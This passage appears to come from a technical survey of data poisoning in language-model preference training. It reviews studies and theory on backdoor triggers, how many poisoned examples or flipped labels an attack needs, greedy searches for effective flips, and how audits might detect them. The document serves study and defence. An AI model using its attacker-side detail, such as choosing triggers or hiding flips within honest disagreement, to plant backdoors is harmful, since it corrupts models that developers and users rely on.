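Crowdworkers disagreed with more than half of the complaints about nonsense. A thumbs-up was right more often, but a message without any vote was nearly as likely to be good. Xu and colleagues also estimate that about 30 percent of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. To train the next version, they built a reward model from the crowdworkers' judgments as well as the users' votes.

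As with annotators' labels, a pattern is better evidence of an attack than any single vote. A developer could look for many similar prompts or a burst of votes on one subject.

Spammers have already tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with false feedback. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". The filter only sorts email, so the cases are weak evidence of how many votes would change a language model, but they show that people will organise false feedback on a large scale when they can profit from it. Spammers could also check quickly whether their messages were getting through, whereas someone voting on a chatbot's answers may wait months for the next model and never learn whether the votes were used.

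## Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of examples?

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data when an attacker plants a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the attacker instead flips labels on a subject that honest annotators also judge, the effect probably depends on the share of that subject's labels that are flipped. Evidence from preference pairs is limited because the main experiments raised the poisoning rate while keeping the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together.

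The answer matters a lot to a developer who is about to collect more data. Rando and Tramèr's jailbreak backdoor required poisoning 5 percent of 42,500 pairs, or about 2,100. Suppose the developer trains on a million pairs. If the share matters, the attacker needs to poison 50,000 of them, and collecting more honest data is itself a defence. If the number matters, 2,100 are still enough, although they make up only 0.2 percent of the data. Growth would then help the attacker, because a larger project has more annotators to vet.

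### Evidence for a fixed number

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share, comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

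The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The curve they fitted to the results is

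$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well. In a second test, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80 percent at all three dataset sizes they tried.

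Some arithmetic shows why dilution might not help. Suppose each poisoned example pushes the model by an amount $g$ in the attacker's direction, and clean examples do not push along that direction at all. A training step moves the model by the learning rate $\eta$ times the average push in a batch of $B$ examples. One pass over the data takes $n/B$ steps, so the total movement is

$$\eta \times \frac{n}{B} \times \frac{k}{n}\,g = \frac{\eta\,k\,g}{B}$$

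and the size of the dataset cancels out. More clean data weakens the average step but adds steps in the same proportion. If the developer instead stops after a fixed number of steps, $n$ no longer cancels, and the share matters again. Real training is messier, because the pushes shrink as the model learns and most optimizers rescale them. Still, the formula implies that a higher learning rate should reduce the number of examples needed, and it did. In the German test, raising the learning rate sixteenfold lowered the number from 90 to 20.

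*LLM Hypnosis* gives a similar explanation for its dilution test, which used votes instead of written examples. With 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 2,000, the model chose false financial headlines 81 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. The poisoned share fell from 10 to 1 percent when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, but the model still chose the false headlines 73 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while the clean votes mostly push in unrelated directions and so cannot cancel them. The test covered only choices between two given statements, not open-ended answers.

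Both results are limited because the extra clean data had little to do with the attack. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, the number of clean examples of refusing a harmful request always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and only the harmless instruction data grew. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer added many more honest examples of the task under attack.

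### Evidence for the share

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 open-weight models on poisoned preference pairs, mostly with DPO. Their attacker can edit prompts and answers as well as labels, as a dataset supplier could. In one attack, a language model rewrote the preferred answers in 3 percent of Anthropic's pairs to mention a target, such as Tesla or Donald Trump. The trigger was a short, everyday question at the end of the prompt.

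The other attack flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In 5 percent of pairs, Fu and colleagues added the trigger and marked the answer that scored worse on one of these measures as preferred. To make the flips less conspicuous, they favoured pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, which are also the pairs honest annotators disagree on most. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, on a scale where two of the clean-behaving models scored about 63. Honesty fell by at most 12 points.

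To see how the poisoning rate affects the outcome, they varied it from 0.01 to 5 percent in the first attack and fitted a line to the logarithm of the result. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention the target and $r$ is the poisoning rate. The formula gives these values:

| Poisoning rate | Answers that mention Tesla |
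|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

For this target, the formula from Fu and colleagues predicts almost no effect when less than 1 percent of the data is poisoned, and most of the effect between 3 and 5 percent. That seems nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. The formula also cannot hold everywhere. For mentions of Trump by the same model, where the fit was looser, it predicts a frequency above 100 percent at a poisoning rate of 3 percent.

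The dataset never changed size, so the relation doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters. If $r$ is the number of poisoned pairs divided by a constant, a formula using the number would fit equally well.

The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the poisoning rate. With 3 percent of the pairs poisoned, the everyday question raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points, while a phrase unrelated to the conversation raised them by 94 points. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, since an inspector would also spot the unrelated phrase more easily.

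A backdoor can respond to triggers that never appeared in training. Fu and colleagues added the year 2024 or 2025 to poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to clean ones. Llama-3-8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness with each year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 with 2024 and 2025. It scored 28 with 2026 and 32 with 2027, although those years were not in the training data. The model had evidently learned a rule about later years, so a developer who searched only for the two poisoned years would underestimate the backdoor.

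Rando and Tramèr come closest to arguing that the share matters. They found that two passes at a poisoning rate of 3 percent gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 percent, and they suggest that the rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen during training. But the second pass reused the same prompts and reward model, so the result may only mean that new poisoned pairs strengthen the backdoor more than repeats of old ones. That would be compatible with a backdoor needing a fixed number of poisoned pairs.

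### Are larger models safer?

Larger models are no safer than smaller ones, and they are more vulnerable to some attacks. Rando and Tramèr found that the jailbreak backdoor emerged at the same rate in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed. When the poisoning aimed to make a model mention a target, the average rise in the mention rate for the Qwen-2.5 family was 8 percentage points at half a billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The larger of the two Yi-1.5 models was slightly more resistant than the smaller, though neither was very vulnerable.

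Their results for flipped labels are much less mixed. In all six model families they tested at more than one size, the larger models lost more quality when the trigger appeared. For Qwen-2.5, the average loss grew with each increase in size, from 16 points for the smallest model to 33 for the largest. This may be partly because better models have more quality to lose.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. The share of triggered prompts on which a model wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries rose steeply with model size, from 13 to 52 to 93 percent. The poison consisted of documents, not labels, and nobody has run the experiment on a model of commercial size.

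### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Both hypotheses assume that clean data either weakens an attack or has no effect on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data made a backdoor much stronger.

Their main experiment relies on the odd fact that a language model can pick up a trait from text written by another copy of itself, even if the text shows no sign of the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy trained on this mixture answered in German to 72 percent of questions that mentioned Michael, but never did so for other names. Training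 on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

The effect also appeared without this kind of hidden transfer. In an experiment with archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B trained on 600 poisoned examples alone adopted a 19th-century persona in 8 percent of its answers to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 modern bird names for other users, it did so in 72 percent.

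An experiment with a small image classifier is the closest parallel to mislabelled preference data. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. After training, the patch made the classifier misread other digits (5, 6, 8 and 9) as 7 in 9.8 percent of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 percent, while adding the same number of images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2 percent. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch nearly always worked, whatever clean data the researchers used. The backdoor therefore did not need clean data, but clean images of the poisoned digits helped it spread to the others.

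Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a toy model in which training can link a trait, such as answering in German, to the task (continuing a list of numbers) or to the trigger (the name Michael). Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be how strongly the task and the trigger each produce the trait, where 1 is the full trait, and let $n_p$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.

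1. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so it only shows that the two credits should add up to 1. The cost of missing this total is $n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2$.
2. Training also favours small changes to the original model, which adds a cost of $a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$. The task takes up most of the text and the name is a single word, so crediting the task requires a smaller change. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$.
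3. Clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so any credit given to the task now causes errors. They add a cost of $q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2$, where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for exactly the same task.
4. The total cost is lowest when the trigger's credit is

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give the trigger 3 percent of the credit. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 63 percent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76 percent. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 3 percent. With only 500 poisoned examples, the trigger's share of the credit never exceeds 25 percent, however much clean data the developer adds.

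Most of this matches the experiments. General instruction data did not help the model learn the German backdoor, and with 100,000 clean lists the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn it at all. But the toy model does not explain why Gemma, a Google model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also does not predict that enough clean lists still dilute the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor faded as the clean lists increased from 50,000 to 200,000, apparently because many training batches then contained no poison. With 1,500 poisoned lists, it survived up to 400,000 clean ones.

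Some poisoned data works without this help. When Clarke and colleagues used a dataset of risky financial advice, the poisoned examples alone made the model misbehave, and clean data mainly confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger. That also helps an attacker, because it hides the backdoor from routine tests.

### Can the findings be reconciled?

Only some of these experiments concern human feedback, and fewer still varied the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison.

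| Study | What the model learned from | Varied clean data separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Written documents and answers | Yes |
| Clarke and colleagues | Written answers, image labels | Yes |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | Votes on single answers | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Preference pairs | No |
| Rando and Tramèr | Preference pairs | No |

Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent threshold as a case where clean data weakens poison. But Rando and Tramèr never added clean pairs to a fixed set of poisoned ones, so the threshold could just as well be a fixed count of about 2,100 poisoned pairs.

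The results are fairly consistent if the effect of clean data depends on how it relates to the poison. Clean data on other subjects neither contradicts nor explains the poisoned examples, so the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it did for Souly and colleagues. Clean data on the same task but without the trigger can help the model learn the trigger. Preference datasets contain plenty of such data. In the jailbreak experiment, the honest pairs covered the same kinds of harmful request as the poisoned ones, with the opposite labels and no secret word. We don't know whether they strengthened the backdoor, because no published experiment has looked for this effect in preference labels.

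The order of training also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the later clean examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Sanderson and colleagues likewise found that DPO on clean preference pairs switched off a backdoor from earlier fine-tuning. Clean data therefore helps a developer more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in, although backdoors from pretraining have survived later training on clean data.

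If an attacker can only flip labels, however, honest labels on the same subject directly contradict the poisoned ones. In the earlier example of a rare subject with only ten pairs, five flips lowered the best reward gap to −0.85, so the careless answer scored higher. If the developer collects 90 more honest labels on that subject, with four in five favoring the cautious answer, the gap rises to 1.10 and the cautious answer scores higher again. Adding 90,000 labels on an unrelated subject, such as poetry, would instead leave the gap at −0.85.

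## How few flipped labels can be enough in theory?

There is no single theoretical minimum number of flipped labels. In a simple model, the number an attacker needs depends on how strongly the honest labels move training away from the attacker's goal, and on whether the dataset contains pairs whose flips would move it closer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, which Yang, Xu and Lai presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, works out both conditions exactly for log-linear models trained with DPO.

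In such a model, an answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$, where the features $\psi(x,y)$ are a fixed list of numbers and training changes only the weights $\theta$.

### The effect of one flip

Let $\Delta\psi = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. In a log-linear model, the gap between the implied rewards in the DPO loss is then simply $m = \beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The pair's contribution to the gradient is

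$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi \ \text{ with the honest label}, \qquad +\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi \ \text{ with the flipped label.}$$

Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The shift does not depend on the gap $m$, so it stays the same throughout training. The flip has no effect if the two answers have identical features. This was true of 35,256 of the 160,000 training pairs that Yang and colleagues took from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes.

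### Flips that add up to a target

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. The loss in this analysis includes an extra penalty of strength $\lambda$ on moving away from the reference policy, which gives it a single lowest point, where the gradient is zero. At $\theta^\dagger$ the honest data produce a gradient $g^\dagger$ that is not zero, so training would move away again. The attacker has to choose a set $F$ of pairs whose shifts cancel it:

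$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = -g^\dagger$$

For example, take $\beta = 0.1$, two features and three pairs with feature differences of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Flipping their labels shifts the gradient by (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1) respectively. If the attacker needs a total shift of (0.2, 0.1), the only way to get it is to flip the first two pairs. No choice of flips gives (−0.2, 0.1), because none of the shifts has a negative first number. A target can therefore be unreachable even when it is close to what the honest data would have produced.

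An attacker may only need to get close to the target weights. If the flips leave a remainder no longer than $\varepsilon$, training ends within $\varepsilon/c$ of those weights, where $c$ is the smallest curvature of the loss.

Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time as the dataset grows. This offers developers little reassurance, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an attacker can settle for an approximate solution to an easier case.

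### A minimum number of flips

The analysis assumes that no feature vector is longer than 1. Two answers' features then differ by at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The number of flips must therefore satisfy

$$|F| \ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target gradient of length 40, the attacker needs at least $40/0.2 = 200$ flips. An attacker who can tolerate a remainder of length 2 needs at least 190.

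Two hundred flips would be enough only if the two answers in every flipped pair had exactly opposite features and all the shifts pointed the same way. If the feature differences had a length of 0.5 instead of 2, the minimum would rise to 800, and it would be higher still if they pointed in different directions.

The formula also matches the earlier explanation of why some attacks need a fixed share of poisoned examples and others a fixed number. The loss here is a sum over pairs, so doubling the dataset with more pairs of the same kind roughly doubles both the honest pull and the minimum number of flips, which leaves the required share unchanged. But if the honest pairs have no bearing on the attacker's goal, only the penalty $\lambda$ counteracts the flips, and more clean data does not raise the minimum number.

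### Proving that an attack is impossible

The same geometry yields two certificates, conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can reach a given target, whatever method the attacker uses. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the shifts, $B$ the length of the longest shift, and $\mu$ the coherence, the largest overlap in direction between any two shifts (0 if all are perpendicular, 1 if two lie along the same line). An attack is impossible if either of these holds:

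$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\lVert V\rVert_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big[K+\mu K(K-1)\big]$$

The spectral norm $\lVert V\rVert_2$ measures how much the shifts can reinforce one another across the whole dataset. The second condition uses the fact that $K$ parallel shifts add up to a length of $KB$, but $K$ perpendicular shifts add up to only $\sqrt{K}B$.

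In two samples of 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, the coherence was 0.807 for pairs chosen at random and 0.263 for pairs chosen to differ in direction. With a target gradient of length 40, $B = 0.2$ and no tolerance, the second certificate would rule out attacks of up to 222 flips at the higher coherence and up to 388 at the lower. The simple bound rules out attacks of fewer than 200 flips, so the gain is modest. In a large dataset the gain may vanish, because a single pair of near-duplicates brings the coherence close to 1.

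A failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists. A developer would also struggle to use a certificate in practice, because $g^\dagger$ depends on the honest labels, which the developer may no longer have, and on a guess about what the attacker wants. The developer can still compute $B$, $\mu$ and $\lVert V\rVert_2$ correctly from poisoned data, since flipping a label only reverses the direction of its shift.

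### Searching for the flips

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes two ways to search for a set of flips. One treats the problem as finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid generated by the shifts, with a penalty that discourages using any shift more than once. This method can find the smallest set under certain conditions but is too slow for more than a few dozen pairs. The other method is greedy and repeatedly picks the pair whose shift best lines up with the shift still needed.

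In the tests on Stanford Human Preferences, the researchers chose some pairs at random, added up their shifts, and checked whether the algorithms could recover the chosen pairs from the total. When 7 of 50 pairs were chosen, both algorithms found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the model's answer probabilities 0.224 away from those of a cleanly trained model, about 19 times the remaining distance to the target. When 10 pairs were chosen in each sample of 401, the greedy method made more wrong choices on the random sample than on the low-coherence one.

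These tests show that the search works when a solution exists, but not how often a harmful target can be reached with few flips. Flipping seven of 50 labels is also a poisoning rate of 14 percent. A later experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative because it had no planted solution. They aimed for the opposite of what the model had learned from clean data, and ran the greedy search on 6,000 pairs each from Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback.

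| Labels flipped | Part of the target gradient left uncancelled | Divergence from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67–70% | 0.010–0.015 |
| 10% | 48–52% | 0.024–0.035 |
| 20% | 24–27% | 0.049–0.083 |
| 30% | 10–17% | 0.071–0.120 |

At 5 percent, the attack fell far short of reversing everything the model had learned. That goal is extreme, and a narrower one would leave a smaller gradient to cancel. The greedy search may also have missed a better set. Still, the result fits Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that making a model generally harmful without a trigger required flipping about a quarter of the labels.

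The direction of the shift a flip causes matters as well as its size. In a larger test, Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels in three ways. Random flips produced a divergence of 0.041 from the clean model, compared with 0.155 for flips on the pairs with the largest shifts and 0.289 for flips aimed at the target. Only 42 percent of the aimed flips fell on the pairs with the largest shifts, so a defence that removes those pairs before training would miss the other 58 percent.

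### Injecting pairs instead of flipping labels

An attacker who injects pairs has more freedom, since the new pairs can point in any direction. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can find two answers with any desired difference in features, and calculate how many such pairs are enough. Leaving out rounding and small terms for the attacker's tolerance, their upper bounds are

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \le \frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{\xi}, \qquad \hat n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le \frac{\bar n\beta+\lambda}{\xi}\,\lVert\bar\theta-\theta^\dagger\rVert\,\big(3\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert+\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert\big)$$

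Here $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\xi$ is about 0.28, $\omega^\dagger$ is the weight vector of a reward model that would lead to the target, and $\bar\theta$ is the parameter vector that DPO training on clean data would produce. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of clean pairs. With 42,500 clean pairs, $\lambda = 1$ and $\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert = 1$, the RLHF bound is about 300,000 injected pairs, or seven times the number of clean pairs.

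This upper bound guarantees that a number of injected pairs that grows with the dataset is enough, but far fewer might also be enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reads too much into the bound by citing it as evidence that an attacker needs that many. The lower bound for DPO given earlier falls as the clean dataset grows, and there is no lower bound for RLHF with clean data present.

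This limits the comparison between the two methods. Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. If the ratio is above 1, DPO must take more poison than RLHF, but a ratio below 1 doesn't show which takes more. With 1,000 clean pairs, $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, and a reward model that uses the same features as the policy, the ratio passes 1 only when the target is about 200 units from the reference policy. At that distance, poisoning DPO would take nearly 150,000 injected pairs. A heavier penalty lowers that figure.

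The constructions are also conspicuous. In the RLHF attack, the injected pairs are all copies of one pair, so a routine search for duplicates would expose the attack.

### Why a small β helps the attacker

A smaller $\beta$ raises the lower bound on flips, which has $\beta$ in its denominator, but it may not protect the model in practice. With a target gradient of length 40, cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the minimum from 200 flips to 2,000. But when Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 4 and 5 percent of the pairs for Llama 2 7B, a smaller $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger. They attribute this to the model being freer to move away from its starting point.

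The conflict disappears once we write out the target gradient:

$$g^\dagger = -\beta\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i+\lambda(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The honest labels' contribution to the gradient is also proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ weakens it along with the flips, and the target gradient does not stay at 40. Only the penalty term is unaffected. If that term dominates, a small $\beta$ does make the attack harder, but in ordinary DPO $\lambda$ is zero, so that term vanishes.

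Yang and colleagues derive a bound on how far flipped labels move the model's weights. The bound depends on the disturbance from each flip divided by the curvature of the DPO loss, which holds the weights in place. The disturbance shrinks with $\beta$ and the curvature with $\beta^2$, so the bound grows roughly as $1/\beta$.

In the earlier example of a rare subject with ten pairs, five flips moved the best reward gap from 1.39 to −0.85. DPO reaches the same gap for any $\beta$, but the change in log-odds is the gap divided by $\beta$. The odds of the careless answer are therefore 5.4 times as high as under the reference policy when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 4,800 times as high when $\beta = 0.1$.

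These figures assume that training runs until the loss stops falling. If training stops earlier, weaker gradients could mean slower movement. But Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which should cancel most of that slowdown.

Raising $\beta$ defends against flipped labels, but it restrains learning from honest labels just as much. Without any flips, the gap of 1.39 would multiply the odds of the cautious answer by about a million with $\beta = 0.1$ but by only 16 with $\beta = 0.5$.

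In RLHF, $\beta$ matters only in the second stage. It isn't used to train the reward model, so flipping a label shifts the gradient of a linear reward model by $\Delta\psi$ alone.

### What carries over to language models

The algebra survives in part. For any model trained with DPO, a flip shifts the gradient by exactly

$$\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

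but this vector now changes as the model trains. An attacker can still choose flips that cancel the gradient at the target, but training may never arrive there, because the loss of a neural network can have many resting points. The minimum of $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/2\beta$ doesn't carry over either. It relies on features no longer than 1, and the gradient of a long answer's log-probability has no such limit.

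Yang and colleagues tried the greedy attack on a neural network with only 32 inputs and 8 hidden units. Flipping 30 percent of 6,000 labels cancelled about 90 percent of the gradient at the target, about the same as in the best log-linear test. The network took fixed features as its input, so the test is only a small step towards a language model. Nobody has used the theory to predict how many flips a full-sized model would take and then checked the prediction.

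The general pattern is more trustworthy than the numbers: a narrow goal on a thinly covered subject should take the fewest flips.

The theory counts flips but doesn't account for how suspicious they look. An attacker who wants to pass for an honest annotator can flip only pairs on which honest people often disagree. This restriction can never lower the minimum number of flips, and it may leave no set of flips that works. How much it raises the minimum is unknown, because none of these analyses includes it.

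## Can poisoned labels be told apart from honest disagreement?

A small attack will not show up in a preference dataset's overall error rate, but it can be obvious within the right group of pairs. That group is hard to find because there are many candidates, and honest annotators also disagree more on some subjects than on others.

### Auditing the whole dataset

Suppose a developer suspects poisoning in the 42,537 harmlessness pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues used. Assume that honest annotators mislabel 13 percent of them, the lower of the two rates that Min and colleagues found in Anthropic's data, and that an attacker flips 212 labels at random. About 87 percent of those flips turn a correct label into a wrong one, while the other 13 percent correct an honest mistake. The share of wrong labels therefore rises by

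$$\frac{212\times(0.87-0.13)}{42{,}537} = 0.37 \text{ percentage points}$$

The developer then asks experts to recheck 2,000 random pairs. The standard error of their estimate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13\times 0.87}{2{,}000}} = 0.75 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is twice the rise the experts are looking for. They would have to recheck about 33,000 pairs, or 78 percent of the dataset, for that rise to equal two standard errors. Even then they would notice the attack only about half the time, because the measured rise would be as likely to fall below two standard errors as above.

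The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the honest error rate exactly. Min and colleagues estimated their rate from 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points, nine times the rise caused by poisoning. If the true rate is 25 percent, as the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers suggests, the rise shrinks to 0.25 points. The experts would then have to recheck about 121,000 pairs, nearly three times as many as the dataset contains.

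Even a perfect recheck of every pair would not separate the attacker's labels from honest mistakes. At an honest error rate of 13 percent, it would find about 5,690 wrong labels, only 184 of them the attacker's. A developer could correct them all and have clean data, but would still not know whether anyone had attacked.

Much larger errors have gone unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by manual inspection, months after the release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

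Asking annotators to confirm their own labels may not reveal poisoning. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People objected in only 9 percent of these cases, and in 21 percent they justified the choice with details from the rejected answer. If a data supplier flipped labels after collecting them, many annotators might defend labels they never gave. But the page showed one answer at a time, and people might catch more swaps if they could see both.

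### Finding the right group

The 2,000 rechecked pairs would include about ten of the 212 poisoned ones. If all the poisoned prompts contain a secret word that appears nowhere else, a developer who looks at those ten pairs separately will find about nine with the wrong label, while honest annotators would get one or two of the ten wrong. The audit therefore contains strong evidence of the attack, even though it could not detect the rise in total error.

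The table shows how visible the same 212 flips are in different groups. The topic size and the number of pairs per annotator are invented.

| Group | Error rate without the attack | Error rate with it | Pairs to recheck for a rise of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42,537 pairs | 13% | 13.4% | About 33,000 |
| One topic with 1,000 pairs | 13% | 29% | About 18 |
| One annotator with 425 pairs | 13% | 50% | Fewer than 5 |
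| Each of 20 annotators with 425 pairs | 13% | 15% | About 1,300, more than each one labelled |
| Pairs that contain the trigger | 13% | 87% | 1 or 2 |

An attacker who spreads the flipped labels over 20 accounts is nearly undetectable in any one of them. But if the developer knew that the accounts belonged together, rechecking about 1,300 of their 8,500 pairs would be enough to detect the poisoning.

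When a developer searches many groups of labels, some will look suspicious by chance. Suppose the developer rechecks ten pairs in each group and accepts a 5 percent risk of any false alarm across the whole search. Honest annotators with a 13 percent error rate would get seven or more of the ten wrong in about one in 19,000 groups, so that result is convincing only if the developer has searched fewer than about 950 groups. They would get nine or more wrong in about one in 11 million groups, so that result would still be convincing after a search of more than 500,000.

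The practical problems are greater. The developer may have to pay for new labels in each group, because a random audit contains few labeled pairs from any small group. There are also many combinations of features to check, since a list of 10,000 words and topics gives about 50 million two-item combinations. A list of words would also omit a trigger such as an angry tone unless someone thought to add it.

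Annotators also honestly disagree more about some subjects, such as refusals and contested values, so a search for unusual labels will flag those subjects whether or not anyone has attacked them. To tell poisoning from honest disagreement, the developer needs several trusted people to label the same pairs. If they also disagree with one another, the unusual labels may be honest. If they agree with one another but not with the original labels, something has gone wrong, but the cause could still be careless work or a misunderstood instruction rather than poisoning.

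### What the theory of noisy labels proves

Researchers have studied learning from wrong labels since the 1980s. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. Most of the results are about whether a program can learn to classify correctly despite the noise, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether anyone can find the bad labels.

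In the simplest model, every label has the same independent chance $\eta$ of being wrong. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, gave an efficient method for learning one important class of logical rules at any error rate below one half. Some algebra shows why learning is possible. A rule that is wrong on a share $e$ of the examples disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

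$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,e$$

When $\eta$ is below one half, this number rises with $e$, so the rule that best fits the noisy labels is still the best rule, given enough data. At 13 percent noise the factor $1-2\eta$ is 0.74, the same factor that reduced the attacker's 212 flips to a net gain of 157 wrong labels. But the argument holds only if errors are unrelated to the content of the pair. That condition fails for honest annotators, who disagree more on close pairs, and for a targeted attacker, who deliberately chooses pairs by their content.

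Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, let the noise vary from one input to the next but keep it away from a coin flip. If $p(x)$ is the chance that an annotator prefers answer A in pair $x$, the condition is

$$|2p(x)-1| \ge h \quad\text{for every } x$$

With $h = 0.5$, for example, at least 75 percent of annotators must agree on every pair. The avoidable error then falls roughly as $V/(nh)$ instead of $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $V$ measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. If $V/n$ is 1 in 10,000, the avoidable error is 0.02 percent instead of 1 percent, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

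Preference data also break this condition, since annotators split evenly on ties, but a backdoor can satisfy it. If every label on triggered prompts favours the harmful answer, those labels contain no noise, and the rule that best fits the data includes the backdoor. The theorem guarantees that a program learns the pattern in the labels, regardless of who supplied them.

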